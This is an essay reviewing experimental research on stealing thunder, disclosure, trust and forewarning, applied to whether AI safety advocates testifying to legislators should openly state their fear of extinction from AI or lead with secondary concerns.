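# Hidden and Disclosed Motives in Persuasion: What the Trust Research Predicts for AI Safety Advocates

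## What is being compared when people ask whether to reveal or hide a motive?

Listeners judge a persuader's motives as well as the argument. Someone who wants a new law or a donation may have one reason that matters most to them and several others that they also believe. They can be candid and put the main reason first, or they can use strategic framing, leading with true but secondary reasons because they expect listeners to react badly to the main one. Researchers in psychology, law, marketing and management have run experiments on parts of this choice for more than thirty years, mostly with mock trials, invented companies and laboratory games.

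AI safety advocates, who press for research and rules to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence, face an acute version of this choice. Many of them fear that a future system could escape human control and kill everyone. For example, an advocate who took up the work because of extinction risk might think a legislative committee would find that fear outlandish, and so spend her ten minutes of testimony on voice-cloning fraud and job loss. She believes everything she says, and the bill she supports would help with both problems. Some advocates would call this a mistake. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, urges people who work in AI policy to say what they actually believe.

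A US Senate hearing in May 2023 included a somewhat similar exchange, according to a rush transcript (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an earlier line by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, then asked both what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the senator's worry about jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside him, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the committee what was. Altman then answered that the field might "cause significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction. The Decoder noted that he had named human extinction as the worst case in an interview earlier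 that year. ABC17 News reported that two weeks after the hearing he joined hundreds of AI scientists and researchers in a public warning about extinction.

None of this proves that Altman hid anything. His statement about extinction was public, the senator had just read it aloud, and Altman answered half of a two-part question. He also runs a company that sells the technology, so he is a poor stand-in for a safety advocate. The exchange is still useful because it concerns what a speaker leaves unsaid, and a speaker can leave something unsaid in several ways.

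### Lying, concealing and choosing what to stress

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, sort deception by what the speaker does. Lying by commission is making a false statement, such as claiming that a car's faulty transmission works great. Lying by omission is failing to mention the fault, or letting a buyer's mistaken belief stand. Paltering is using truthful statements to create a false impression. In their example, a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the recruiter interviewed the ten strongest. Both claims are true, but Claire wrongly concludes that the recruiter has good alternatives.

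The committee witness lies if she says that extinction does not worry her. She conceals her motive if a senator remarks "so you're here about jobs" and she does not correct the remark. She palters if she dwells on her months of interviews with fraud victims so that the committee will think fraud is her motive. Strategic framing covers the concealment and the selective emphasis but not the false statement.

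Not all selective emphasis is paltering, since every witness with ten minutes has to leave things out. Two witnesses could give the same testimony word for word, one because the bill deals with fraud and the other because she wants to keep extinction out of sight, and only the second is trying to mislead. A listener cannot tell them apart without other evidence, such as an old blog post or a leaked email, and even then the second witness can reply that everything she said was true. Rogers and his coauthors found that people who palter point to the truth of their words, while the people they palter to point to the impression they were left with. The latter also judged paltering more harshly when it came in reply to a direct question. So a senator who asks the second witness what worries her most puts her in a worse position, even if she repeats exactly what she had planned to say.

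Unlike Claire, who ends up wrong about the thing she is bargaining over, the committee ends up right about fraud and wrong only about the witness. We can't tell from experiments on car sales and job offers whether people would resent that as much.

### Four outcomes

The witness chooses between candor and framing, but she does not fully control what happens after she chooses framing. That leaves four outcomes:

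- Candor: she says at the start that extinction is her main worry, then makes her case on fraud and jobs.
- Undetected framing: she leads with fraud and jobs, and the committee never learns what mainly moves her.
- Exposed framing: she leads with fraud and jobs, and a journalist or an opponent reveals the rest.
- Admitted framing: she leads with fraud and jobs, and later tells the committee the rest herself.

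The four cases differ in what the committee knows at the end. If she is candid, members know her motive. If her framing goes undetected, they don't know her motive or that anything is missing. If someone exposes her, they know her motive, that she held it back, and that somebody else had to tell them. If she admits it late, they know that she held it back but also that she came forward. A bad reaction to exposed framing could therefore be a reaction to the fear of extinction, to the concealment, or to both, and a researcher needs the right comparison group to tell which.

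It also means that whether she should reveal her motive depends on what disclosure is compared with. Candor can easily look worse than undetected framing and better than exposed framing. Her choice is between candor and hiding the motive, which could lead to any of the other three outcomes.

### Which outcomes do researchers compare?

Stealing thunder means revealing damaging information about oneself, or about one's client, before someone else does. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) gave 257 college students one of three versions of an assault trial. In the first, the damaging evidence about the defendant never came up. In the second, the prosecutor raised it. In the third, the defense attorney raised it and the prosecutor then repeated it. The first version matters here because, to a juror, it looks the same as undetected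 framing.

Later experimenters have often dropped that version. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments about Brian, a politician or a doctor who had done something wrong. All participants learned of it, some from Brian and others from an unrelated party. This design can show whether Brian does better by confessing than by being caught, but not whether he would have done better still if nobody had ever found out. The timing also differs. The defense attorney speaks up within the same trial, so jurors experience no period of concealment, which is close to candor. Brian comes forward after the event, which is closer to admitted framing.

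Disclosure researchers usually compare a speaker who reveals something, such as a financial interest or an intent to persuade, with a speaker who says nothing. In one experiment by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, which Glessmer (2025) describes, a teacher told students that she had used AI to grade a test, told them that a teaching assistant had helped, or told them nothing. Students trusted her least when she disclosed using AI.

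Research on trust repair starts even later, after trust has been damaged. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) had participants play a money game over several rounds. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. They varied whether the partner had lied about this beforehand and whether an apology or a promise followed. Because every participant's partner began by returning nothing, the study can't show how the game would have gone with an honest partner.

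| Research on | What researchers usually compare | Closest match for the witness | Usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing thunder | The speaker reveals a damaging fact, or someone else does | Candor or admitted framing against exposed framing | Undetected framing |
| Disclosure | The speaker reveals something, or says nothing | Candor against undetected framing | Exposed framing |
| Trust repair | Apologies, promises or silence after a violation | What to do after exposed or admitted framing | Candor and undetected framing |

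Few researchers compare all of these, though Schilke and Reimann come closer than most. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report that trust fell when people disclosed that they had used AI, and fell further when someone else exposed them. Disclosure therefore looks like a mistake compared with silence, but sensible compared with being exposed. However, the people in these experiments disclosed their use of a tool, while the witness is holding back a motive.

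Filling the gaps by comparing the harm from disclosure in one set of experiments with the harm from exposure in another assumes that jurors judging a defendant and students judging a teacher react on the same scale to the same kind of secret. There isn't much reason to think they do.

### Trust in the speaker and agreement with the message

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor them. Passing the $6 is trust in this sense, because the partner may return nothing. People can also cooperate without trust. A senator who already wants a fraud bill can work with the witness without trusting her, since their aims coincide and the senator's staff can check her figures. Trust starts to matter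 when the committee has to take her word for something, such as whether a proposed safety test would catch a dangerous system.

They name three grounds on which people find someone trustworthy:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets a person have influence in some specific domain. An engineer may have a great deal of it on software and very little on labor markets.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the person seems to want to do good to the one who trusts them, apart from any profit motive.
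- Integrity is the perception that the person holds to principles that the one who trusts finds acceptable. Matching words to actions counts toward it, and so does what credible third parties report.

Ability, integrity and goodwill can each vary without the others. Mayer and his coauthors describe a mentor with excellent skills and a reputation for honesty to whom a junior employee still wouldn't confess a mistake, because the mentor has no particular attachment to the employee. They also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before there has been time to learn about the other person's goodwill. The paper doesn't test this prediction from their model, but if it is right, it applies to most witnesses, because a committee meets them only once.

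For the witness, the three grounds can move in different directions. If she opens with extinction, members may think her more honest but less sensible. If a journalist exposes her hidden motive, that mainly damages trust in her integrity. It needn't reduce trust in her benevolence much, because fearing that everyone will die is hardly selfish, whereas a hidden payment from a competitor would damage both. An experiment with a single "trust" score can't separate these effects. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues did better by taking separate ratings of trustworthiness and expertise, which roughly track integrity and ability.

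Agreement is also separate from trust. A senator can trust the witness and still vote against her bill, or distrust her and vote for it because the fraud figures hold up. A choice that raises trust can therefore lower agreement. *Deliberation, context, emotion and trust*, an in-depth interview study of German adults' COVID-19 vaccination decisions, concluded that the public needs open information about scientific results to trust the process, but also reacts sensitively to unsettling messages about side effects. Interviews can't show how large either effect is, but these suggest that frank health officials may win trust and lose some vaccinations.

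So it matters what an experimenter measured. A mock-trial verdict is closer to a measure of agreement, and a sincerity rating is closer to a measure of trust. Given the same results, an advocate who needs one vote this month could reasonably choose differently from one who expects to come back every year for a decade.

### Reading effect sizes

Experimenters measure outcomes on different scales, from nine-point ratings to dollars passed, so they convert their results to standardized effect sizes. The two common ones are d and r. Suppose one bus route to work averages 28 minutes and another averages 30, and times on each route vary from day to day with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 minutes. Dividing the 2-minute difference by 10 gives d = 0.2. The other measure, r, is the correlation between the route taken and the length of the trip, where 0 means no relationship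 and 1 a perfect one. With equal numbers of trips on each route, r = d / √(d² + 4), or 0.10 here. The conversion table by the Memory and Learning Lab (2024) gives the same figure, and lists an r of 0.37 for a d of 0.8, which would be an 8-minute gap.

A d of 0.2 is hard to notice on any one morning. If the times follow a bell curve, the route that is faster on average will be faster on about 56 mornings in 100, compared with about 71 in 100 at a d of 0.8. But saving 2 minutes on each of 220 working days adds up to more than seven hours a year. Funder and Ozer (2019) make the general point in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that even a reliably estimated r of .05 is very small for a single event but can matter in the not very long run.

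Minutes on a bus add up because each morning is a new trip, but it is less clear whether effects on trust add up too. A committee that has lowered its trust in a witness once may lower it again at every hearing, or may get used to her and stop noticing. A study in which participants read one message about one politician on one occasion can't show which.

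## Does admitting damaging facts first reduce the harm?

Trial lawyers face a version of the witness's choice whenever a client has something awkward in her past. Suppose a woman sues her employer for discrimination, and an earlier employer had fired her. Her lawyer can ask her about the firing in front of the jury, or he can leave it out and hope the other side does too. Stanchi (2008), in *Playing with Fire*, found lawyers sharply divided over this. Some would raise the firing early, so that the jury first hears of it in the most favorable terms. Others hold to "sponsorship theory", which says a lawyer should almost never introduce a bad fact himself. On this theory, jurors assume he is presenting the best case he can, so they will conclude that the firing must be important and that no better explanation exists.

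Both groups think that jurors see a lawyer as biased toward his client. They disagree about what jurors infer when he volunteers a damaging fact. Jurors might decide that he is honest, or that the fact was too serious to leave out. After reviewing the psychology, Stanchi mostly sided with disclosure, but only for lawyers with a good answer to the bad fact. She thought that lawyers with a weak answer may do better to keep quiet.

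### The mock trials of 1993

*The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation* (Struthers and McMinn, 2012) describes the assault trial that Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle had earlier staged for student jurors, in which a man was charged with battery after an argument. The damaging fact was his two earlier convictions for the same crime. The second trial, with 148 students, was a civil negligence case about asbestos. The damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's key witness, and either the witness himself raised it, the opposing attorney did, or nobody did.

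In both trials, the evidence did less harm when students first heard it from the side it hurt. In the battery trial, students who first heard about the defendant's convictions from the defense rated him less guilty than students who first heard about them from the prosecutor. Williams and colleagues also found that disclosing the evidence first raised credibility. Their path analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, suggested that verdicts changed because credibility had risen.

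In a master's thesis, *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, Kotowski (2004) reviewed the courtroom and political experiments up to that time and found the same order in them. Speakers did best when the damaging fact never came out, next best when they revealed it themselves, and worst when somebody else did.

Lawyers seem to act on this already. Stanchi notes that most of them won't volunteer adverse information when the rules don't require it and the other side is unlikely to find it. She also cites a 1972 survey in which 93 percent of lawyers in Washington, D.C., said they would not disclose an adverse legal authority that opposing counsel had failed to cite. Lawyers mainly disagree about whether to volunteer facts that will probably come out anyway.

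### How close does confession come to silence?

Some early experiments with politicians suggested that admitting a scandal does little more harm than keeping it secret. If that were generally true, nobody would need to estimate the chance of exposure very carefully, because disclosing first would do little harm even if the secret would never have come out. Kotowski describes an experiment by Ondrus and Williams in which a candidate admitted taking part in a scandal, and voters became almost as willing to vote for him as if there had been no scandal. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) describes a similar experiment by Baldwin, in which participants learned of a scandal from a politician running for reelection, learned of it from a newspaper, or heard nothing about it. When the politician revealed it himself, participants liked him almost as much as those who had heard nothing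 did, and said they were almost as willing to vote for him. Neither description gives the sample size, and as far as they show, neither experiment was published in a journal.

In a study by Zablocki, a woman flirted with male participants in a waiting room and then asked them out. Some of the men later learned, either from her or from the label on a pill bottle, that she had a sexually transmitted infection. Kotowski reports that 70 percent of the men agreed to a date when she told them, 60 percent when they never found out, and 50 percent when they saw the bottle. Struthers and McMinn report that the differences were not statistically significant because the sample was small. The 10-point difference between telling the men and staying silent is probably noise, especially since hearing about an infection is unlikely to have made anyone keener.

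Other studies found that disclosure did much more harm. In Law's study, participants found a potential sexual partner with HIV far more desirable when they didn't know his status than when they did, whoever had told them. One story in Kotowski's own experiment was about a man who applied for a job as a bank teller after his previous employer had fired him for stealing money. Students rated how persuasive he was from 1 to 100, and he averaged 67 when the theft never came up and about 44 when he admitted it.

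Confessing a damaging fact may work almost as well as saying nothing when the fact reflects badly on the speaker but has little to do with the decision, and much less well when the fact is itself a reason to say no. A bank, for example, has an obvious reason not to hire a thief as a teller, however honest he is about it. This is only a guess, because nobody seems to have varied relevance directly and the experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, admitting her fear of extinction would hurt the committee witness much more if senators saw it as a reason to doubt her judgment on the whole fraud bill than if they saw it as irrelevant to the bill.

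### Companies

Most later researchers moved the idea from the courtroom to crisis communication, the study of what organizations should say when something goes wrong. Struthers and McMinn describe an experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen in which participants read that one of Pepsi's products was making people sick. Participants saw the company as more likeable and credible when it had announced the problem itself.

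Fennis and Stroebe ran three small experiments on Dutch students, 210 in all. In the first, 65 students read about AescuMed, an invented drug company whose cholesterol pill could cause headaches. About half read that the company had called a press conference to announce the side effect, and the rest read that a monitoring agency had discovered it. The students could then order a free CD-ROM with a health check made by the company. Of those who read that AescuMed had announced the side effect, 59 percent ordered it (20 of 34), against 13 percent of the others (4 of 31). The gap is surprisingly large, but with so few people in each group the real difference could be much smaller. Still, this is one of the few results in the field in which participants did something besides fill in a rating scale.

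In the second experiment, 71 students read about a paint and chemicals company that had spilled waste into the Rhine. Either the company or an environmental group revealed the spill, and older headlines on the same web page gave the company a good or a bad track record. Trust ratings on a 5-point scale were as follows.

| Company's earlier reputation | Company revealed the spill | Environmental group revealed it |
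|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.83 | 2.31 |
| Good | 2.77 | 2.78 |

Admitting the damaging facts first helped only the company with the poor record. The third experiment, about an insurer that had wrongly rejected customers' claims, found the same pattern when the bad reputation was made worse, but this time the admission didn't raise the disreputable company to the level of the respected one. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that a good reputation protects a company from the suspicion that it was hiding something, and that people are more surprised, and so more impressed, when a disreputable company admits a problem first.

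Unknown sources, as well as disreputable ones, can gain from disclosing damaging facts first. AescuMed gained the most, and it was an invented company that the students had no opinion of beforehand. A witness the committee has never met is closer to AescuMed than to either version of the paint company. A well-known scientist with a good name might be closer to the respected version. On these results, she would gain little by going first and lose little if somebody exposed her, since trust in the respected company was about the same whether it or someone else revealed the bad news. None of the three experiments included a version in which the bad news never came out.

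The advantage may also depend on where the audience lives. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries. In each pair, one organization had disclosed its own bad news and the other had not. They concluded that the strategy may not work equally well everywhere. Six pairs can't establish much because real crises differ in so many ways, but the experiments in this section provide little evidence against that conclusion, since nearly all of them used university students in North America or western Europe.

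### What does it add to explain why one is confessing?

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues asked what a person should say when he confesses. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about Brian Wallace, a politician who had spoken out against corruption and whose team then accepted money from a banned donor. In every version he had returned the money. The students rated his trustworthiness from 1 to 9:

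- When an oversight committee revealed the donation, he averaged 3.76.
- When he revealed it himself, he averaged 4.75.
- When he revealed it and explained why he was coming forward, he averaged 5.63. He said that he didn't want to break the public's trust and that dishonesty is unjust.

The middle of the scale is 5, so the students distrusted Brian when the committee exposed him and were about neutral when he explained himself. Describing how his team found the donation worked as well as giving his reasons, with an average rating of 5.73. Doing both was no better than doing one, so the students probably weren't just rewarding a longer statement.

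A pooled analysis combined this experiment with five others, with 1,573 participants in total. It included some experiments that had not shown the effect clearly, which was good practice because researchers often leave weak results unpublished. In two of the six, Brian was a doctor who had failed to look after a patient properly. Across all six, people who confessed were rated higher than those who were exposed on trustworthiness (r = .13), credibility (r = .09) and expertise (r = .08). Giving reasons for confessing raised trustworthiness further and credibility a little, but not expertise. That makes sense, since a doctor who explains why he feels bound to admit a mistake tells patients about his principles but not his skill.

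An r of .13 normally corresponds to a d of about 0.26, which is modest, but Brian's averages suggest a larger effect. Ratings in the main experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 1.8, so the one-point gap between being exposed and confessing is a d of more than 0.5, yet the paper reports an r of only .14. The paper seems to measure each gap against the variation in the whole sample instead of the variation within the two groups being compared. The r values are therefore more useful for ranking the effects than for judging their size. The paper also reports r = .13 both for confession and for the extra trustworthiness from giving reasons, but the test statistic for the extra gain is about half as large (3.61 against 6.97), so that gain is probably about half as large too.

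The witness could easily copy Brian's explanation. After saying that extinction is her main worry, she could add that she is telling the committee because members ought to know why she is there. Nobody has tested this kind of explanation when the speaker is disclosing a worry rather than a misdeed.

### Why would going first help?

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and they lead to different advice.

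The most popular explanation is that listeners infer honesty. They expect a speaker to protect himself, so when he says something that hurts him, they conclude that he is honest and give more weight to everything else he says. Kotowski traces this idea to an experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, who gave participants the transcript of a talk along with details of the speaker's background and audience. When those details led participants to expect a biased talk and the speaker argued the other way, they found him more sincere and more persuasive. Kotowski also retells Robert Cialdini's story about a waiter who warned customers off the dish they had ordered and recommended a slightly cheaper one. The customers trusted him, ordered more and gave him bigger tips than his colleagues received.

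The evidence for this explanation is decent but incomplete. The 1993 path analysis supports it. In Fennis and Stroebe's third experiment, trust in the insurer also explained some of the gain in students' overall opinion of it, but controlling for trust reduced the effect only from .20 to .16. Dolnik, Case and Williams tested for the same path with mock jurors in 2003 and found that credibility did not explain the benefit. Kotowski objects that neither courtroom study measured credibility well. The 1993 study combined one question each on whether the speaker was trustworthy, prepared and convincing, so a speaker who seemed honest but unprepared could get the same total as one who seemed well prepared but shifty. He also points out that a benefit can run through two paths at once, in which case controlling for one of them won't make it disappear.

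A second explanation is that listeners change their minds about the fact. They have already formed a good impression of the speaker, and the easiest way to fit a bad fact into it is to decide that the fact isn't so bad. For example, they might put two earlier convictions for battery down to a rough patch in a man's youth. Dolnik and her coauthors favored this explanation. Fennis and Stroebe describe the reverse case, in which people who learn something from a third party infer that the company was hiding it and that it must therefore be serious. Kotowski tested the explanation by asking his students how negative the damaging fact was. Students who had heard it from the speaker rated it no less negative than students who had heard it from someone else, and their average ratings were slightly more negative in all three of his stories.

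If this second explanation is right, going first could help the witness's cause as well as the impression she makes. Senators might find extinction a less outlandish worry if she raises it calmly, alongside a practical bill, than if they read about it in an opponent's press release.

The last explanation is that people pay less attention to a fact once someone has volunteered it. They find secrets more interesting than openly available information, and later reports of a volunteered fact are no longer news. Ondrus, whose work Struthers and McMinn summarize, showed journalists a story about a candidate who had failed to pay $300,000 in child support. They found the story less interesting when the candidate had revealed this himself. She also counted published newspaper stories and found far fewer about people who had broken their own bad news, although editors placed those stories just as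 prominently. Wigley compared coverage of the sex scandals of Eliot Spitzer, David Paterson, Tiger Woods and David Letterman, and found that the men who spoke first drew much less coverage.

The counts of real coverage are hard to interpret because people may be more willing to confess to smaller scandals, which would get fewer articles anyway. The experiment with journalists doesn't have that problem, but a related experiment had the opposite result. When Ondrus asked participants to write the child-support story themselves, they wrote more if the candidate had come forward. She thought this might be because it was unusual for a politician to volunteer such information.

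Under this explanation, disclosure can reduce the harm even if nobody thinks better of the speaker. The explanation has little relevance to juries, which must hear the evidence whoever raises it first. It would matter much more to an advocate worried about the press, because a reporter can't expose a fear of extinction that the advocate stated at the outset.

Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Stealing thunder*, tested how detailed a confession must be to protect the speaker. They had noticed that public figures often confess in general terms. George W. Bush admitted to past trouble with drinking, which may have been meant to soften the news of a drunk-driving conviction, and Bill Clinton admitted to causing pain in his marriage. In four experiments, detailed confessions protected the speaker, while general and moderately specific ones gave weak protection at best and did not improve people's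 overall opinion of him. All three explanations can account for this. A vague confession carries little risk for the speaker, so it shows little honesty. It also leaves listeners to imagine the details and reporters to look for them. By analogy, a witness who tells a committee that she has "some longer-term concerns" about AI probably doesn't earn the credit she would get for saying that she fears human extinction.

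### When does it stop working?

Part of the benefit may depend on people not paying close attention. Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006), in *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, varied how easily mock jurors could follow a trial. Some heard a recording that was quiet, fast and full of difficult words, and others heard a clear one. Going first reduced guilty verdicts only among jurors who heard the difficult recording. The researchers concluded that jurors who couldn't follow the arguments fell back on an impression of credibility, while jurors who could follow them judged the evidence. (Struthers and McMinn, who describe the recordings, state this result the wrong way round.)

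This is bad news for anyone hoping to persuade a careful audience, such as a senator's staff, who can take their time reading testimony. But Kotowski reports that Ondrus and Williams found a larger benefit among people who weren't distracted. He thought his own results were weak because his students were too bored to think about the stories, which would also mean that the benefit depends on attention. The benefit might require moderate attention, enough to notice who is speaking but not enough to weigh the evidence. That would fit both findings, but researchers could explain almost any pair of results this way after seeing them. It isn't yet clear whether a careful audience gives more or less credit for candor.

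Listeners may also see the confession as a tactic. The honesty explanation works only if people believe that the speaker is acting against his own interest, so they have less reason to credit him once they realize that confessing helps him. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, as showing that a confession can seem self-serving. An opposing lawyer could therefore tell jurors that the defense mentioned the convictions only because the prosecutor was about to. Lee found a related limit in *Weathering the crisis* (2016), a study of companies, in which going first was effective among participants who were not explicitly aware that the company's message was meant to persuade them.

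An advocate can weaken this reply by confessing early, because it is strongest when the confession comes late and looks forced. A witness who has said the same thing about extinction in public for years is hard to accuse of a last-minute maneuver, but she also gets less credit for saying it again. Krylova and colleagues (2018), whom Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite, found that people judged a confessor more credible when a third party was unlikely to have discovered the secret. This makes sense, since someone who confesses just before a newspaper publishes the secret has given up very little.

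A speaker has the most reason to confess when exposure is likely, but confessing then impresses people least. When exposure is unlikely, confessing impresses them more but gives away a secret that would probably have stayed hidden. Someone who cares only about her own reputation would want to know how large each effect is. Kotowski tried to measure something close to this by varying whether his students knew that another person might reveal the damaging fact. This knowledge made no detectable difference to credibility or persuasiveness in any of his three stories, so the size of the penalty for an obviously necessary confession is still unknown.

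Researchers also disagree about whether to add a defense. Stanchi advised disclosing only with a good rebuttal at hand. Dolnik and her coauthors compared a bare admission with one that played the fact down, and both worked. In the second version, as Kotowski quotes it, a defendant who had driven after drinking admitted to a couple of drinks "but not enough to become intoxicated". Fennis and Stroebe cite an advertising study by Kamins and Assael in which admitting a product's flaw helped whether or not the advertiser then rebutted it. In Kotowski's thesis, a rebuttal usually made no difference, but in a story about a relationship it made the speaker less persuasive.

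Stanchi's advice may still hold for arguments even if it doesn't hold for misdeeds. A lawyer who cites a precedent against her client and can't explain it away has given the judge a reason to rule against her, and that reason remains even if citing it makes her more credible. A defendant who admits to two drinks has mostly told the jury about himself. The safety advocate's admission is partly like each, because it tells senators what motivates her and also makes a claim about AI that they may want her to defend on the spot.

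### Failed replications

Kotowski tried to reconcile the conflicting results, but his own results conflicted too. He gave 180 students three short stories, one legal, one about the would-be bank teller and one about a relationship. In one version the damaging fact never came up, in another someone else revealed it, and in four more the speaker confessed, with or without a rebuttal and with or without a hint that someone else might reveal it. The table shows average persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 100, with the four kinds of confession averaged together.

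| Story | Fact never came out | Someone else revealed it | Speaker confessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 47.8 | 46.4 | 44.7 |
| Bank job | 66.7 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| Relationship | 58.9 | 50.3 | 57.9 |

Only the relationship story looks like the usual result, and even there the differences between confession and the other two versions were not statistically significant. In the legal story it hardly mattered whether the fact came out at all. The applicant for the bank job did worse when he admitted the theft than when someone else revealed it, as sponsorship theory predicts, but this difference was not significant either. Students rated him as somewhat more credible when he confessed, so they may have thought him honest but still not wanted him handling cash.

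There are reasons to discount the thesis. Students complained about the 25-page questionnaire, and Kotowski had to hand back 33 of the 180 copies because so many answers were missing. Each version had only 30 readers, and their ratings varied so much (a standard deviation of about 24) that he would have missed a true difference of 12 points about half the time or more. That could explain why he found no benefit in the legal story. It is a poor explanation for the bank job story, because chance is unlikely to turn a true gain of 12 points into a measured loss of 9. If confession reliably beats exposure, something else must explain that result, and the best candidate is the relevance of the theft to the job.

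Other studies also found no simple advantage to disclosing first, and they are harder to dismiss together than one at a time. El-Hajje showed participants a video dating advertisement for a recovering alcoholic and found no significant difference between his disclosing this himself and a fact sheet disclosing it. He thought the stigma was too mild to matter. Law also found no significant difference between a man who disclosed his own HIV status and one whose status someone else disclosed. Struthers and McMinn gave 120 students a story about a Black man with a conviction for assault, which either he or the narrator revealed. Who revealed it mattered only in combination with whether his other traits fitted a racial stereotype. When the narrator revealed it, students judged him less guilty if his traits ran against the stereotype.

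Several of these null results concern an illness or a stigma, where the person has done nothing wrong. Confessing to a banned donation shows that a politician holds himself to a standard, but disclosing HIV doesn't show that, and frankness won't win over people who would rather not date someone with HIV. Sincerely holding an alarming belief isn't misconduct either, so the witness's case may be more like these studies than like Brian's.

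There doesn't seem to be a published meta-analysis of the whole field, meaning a study that combines the results of every available experiment, successful or not. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled only their own six experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues only their own four. The unpublished studies include some of the most favorable results, such as those on politicians, as well as several of the failures, so we can't use them to guess which way a full analysis would come out. A meta-analysis could also separate misdeeds from stigmas, and facts that bear on the decision from facts that don't. Until one does, an average effect across the whole field would be a poor guide to what would happen in a committee room.

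## What does it cost to say openly that you are trying to persuade?

Disclosure researchers usually compare disclosing something with saying nothing, and the disclosures they study tend to be about something milder than misconduct. A salesman or adviser may have nothing to admit except that he wants to change the listener's mind, or that he gains if he succeeds.

### Warnings before a message

Forewarning means telling an audience, before or with a message, that it is meant to persuade them. Psychologists mostly expected warnings to reduce persuasion, and one popular explanation was Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, which holds that people who feel someone is threatening their freedom push back to recover it. In persuasion, that is the freedom to hold their own opinion.

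*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined several decades of experiments on warning people about a coming persuasive message. Its two meta-analyses included only appeals that went against participants' existing views, such as a proposal to make students sit comprehensive exams in their final year. One covered studies that measured opinions between the warning and the message, and the other covered studies that measured them after the message.

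Warned participants shifted toward the message's position before receiving it (d = 0.37). Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to give in would rather shift early than look gullible later. The shift was large when participants expected to hear from an expert (d = 0.71), absent when they expected a peer, and close to zero when the experimenter announced that the talk was cancelled. So a staffer who sounds sympathetic the day before a hearing may not have changed his mind.

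After hearing the message, warned participants were less persuaded than those who heard it without a warning (d = -0.38). If we picked one listener from each group at random, the unwarned one would be more persuaded about 61% of the time. Benoit's earlier synthesis of 12 studies found an effect of nearly the same size (r = .18).

Warning people that a message was meant to persuade them reduced persuasion mainly when the topic affected them personally. Six experiments varied this, mostly by telling students that a new university policy would start either immediately or years later. A warning reduced persuasion by d = 0.92 for personally relevant topics and by 0.01 for others. The 0.92 is probably too high, because two experiments by Chen and colleagues, with only 20 and 40 students in the relevant comparisons, found effects larger than 2, while the other four average about 0.65. Even so, the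 difference between the two kinds of topic is large.

Listeners seem to resist because they use the warning to prepare counterarguments. Reactance, the urge to defend one's freedom, is a poor explanation. It predicts more resistance when a speaker announces an intention to change listeners' minds than when the speaker only names the topic and their position, but listeners resisted about equally in the two cases (d = -0.45 and -0.42). When experimenters distracted participants between the warning and the message, the resistance disappeared, and when they asked participants to write down their thoughts, it grew to d = -0.64. Each of these last two results rests on only three studies, but they fit the finding on involvement. A committee's staff, who care about the bill, are the kind of audience that would make the most use of a warning.

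Warned listeners may still end up somewhat persuaded. In the seven studies that included a group who heard neither warning nor message, warned listeners agreed with the message more than that group did (d = 0.21), although under a more cautious statistical model the difference could be zero. Together with the loss of 0.38, this suggests that a warning removes roughly two thirds of the effect the message would have had. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of studies, but an experiment by Romero and colleagues with both comparison groups found about the same proportion.

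The witness would probably lose much less than that by admitting that she wants to persuade. Experimenters normally don't mention an upcoming appeal, so the unwarned participants had little reason to be on guard. Senators already know that every witness wants something. They don't know why she wants it, and the warnings in these studies disclosed the speaker's intent, topic or position, but not the reasons behind it.

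### What people know about persuaders

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in 1994 to explain what people do when they notice someone trying to influence them. Over a lifetime, people build up beliefs about persuaders' motives and tactics. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics, plus assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. People use it to analyze and interpret an attempt to persuade them and to decide how to respond.

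Friestad and Wright also argued that noticing a tactic can change the meaning of what came before. If a friend praises a restaurant and you later learn that he owns a share in it, his praise starts to sound like a sales pitch. A senator might reinterpret a fraud expert's testimony in the same way after learning that she is mainly afraid of extinction.

Coping usually means resisting, though it doesn't have to. Eisend and Tarrahi's *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis of research on the model, reports that most studies have found that persuasion knowledge leads to more coping and less favorable opinions of what marketers do, but that the findings vary considerably.

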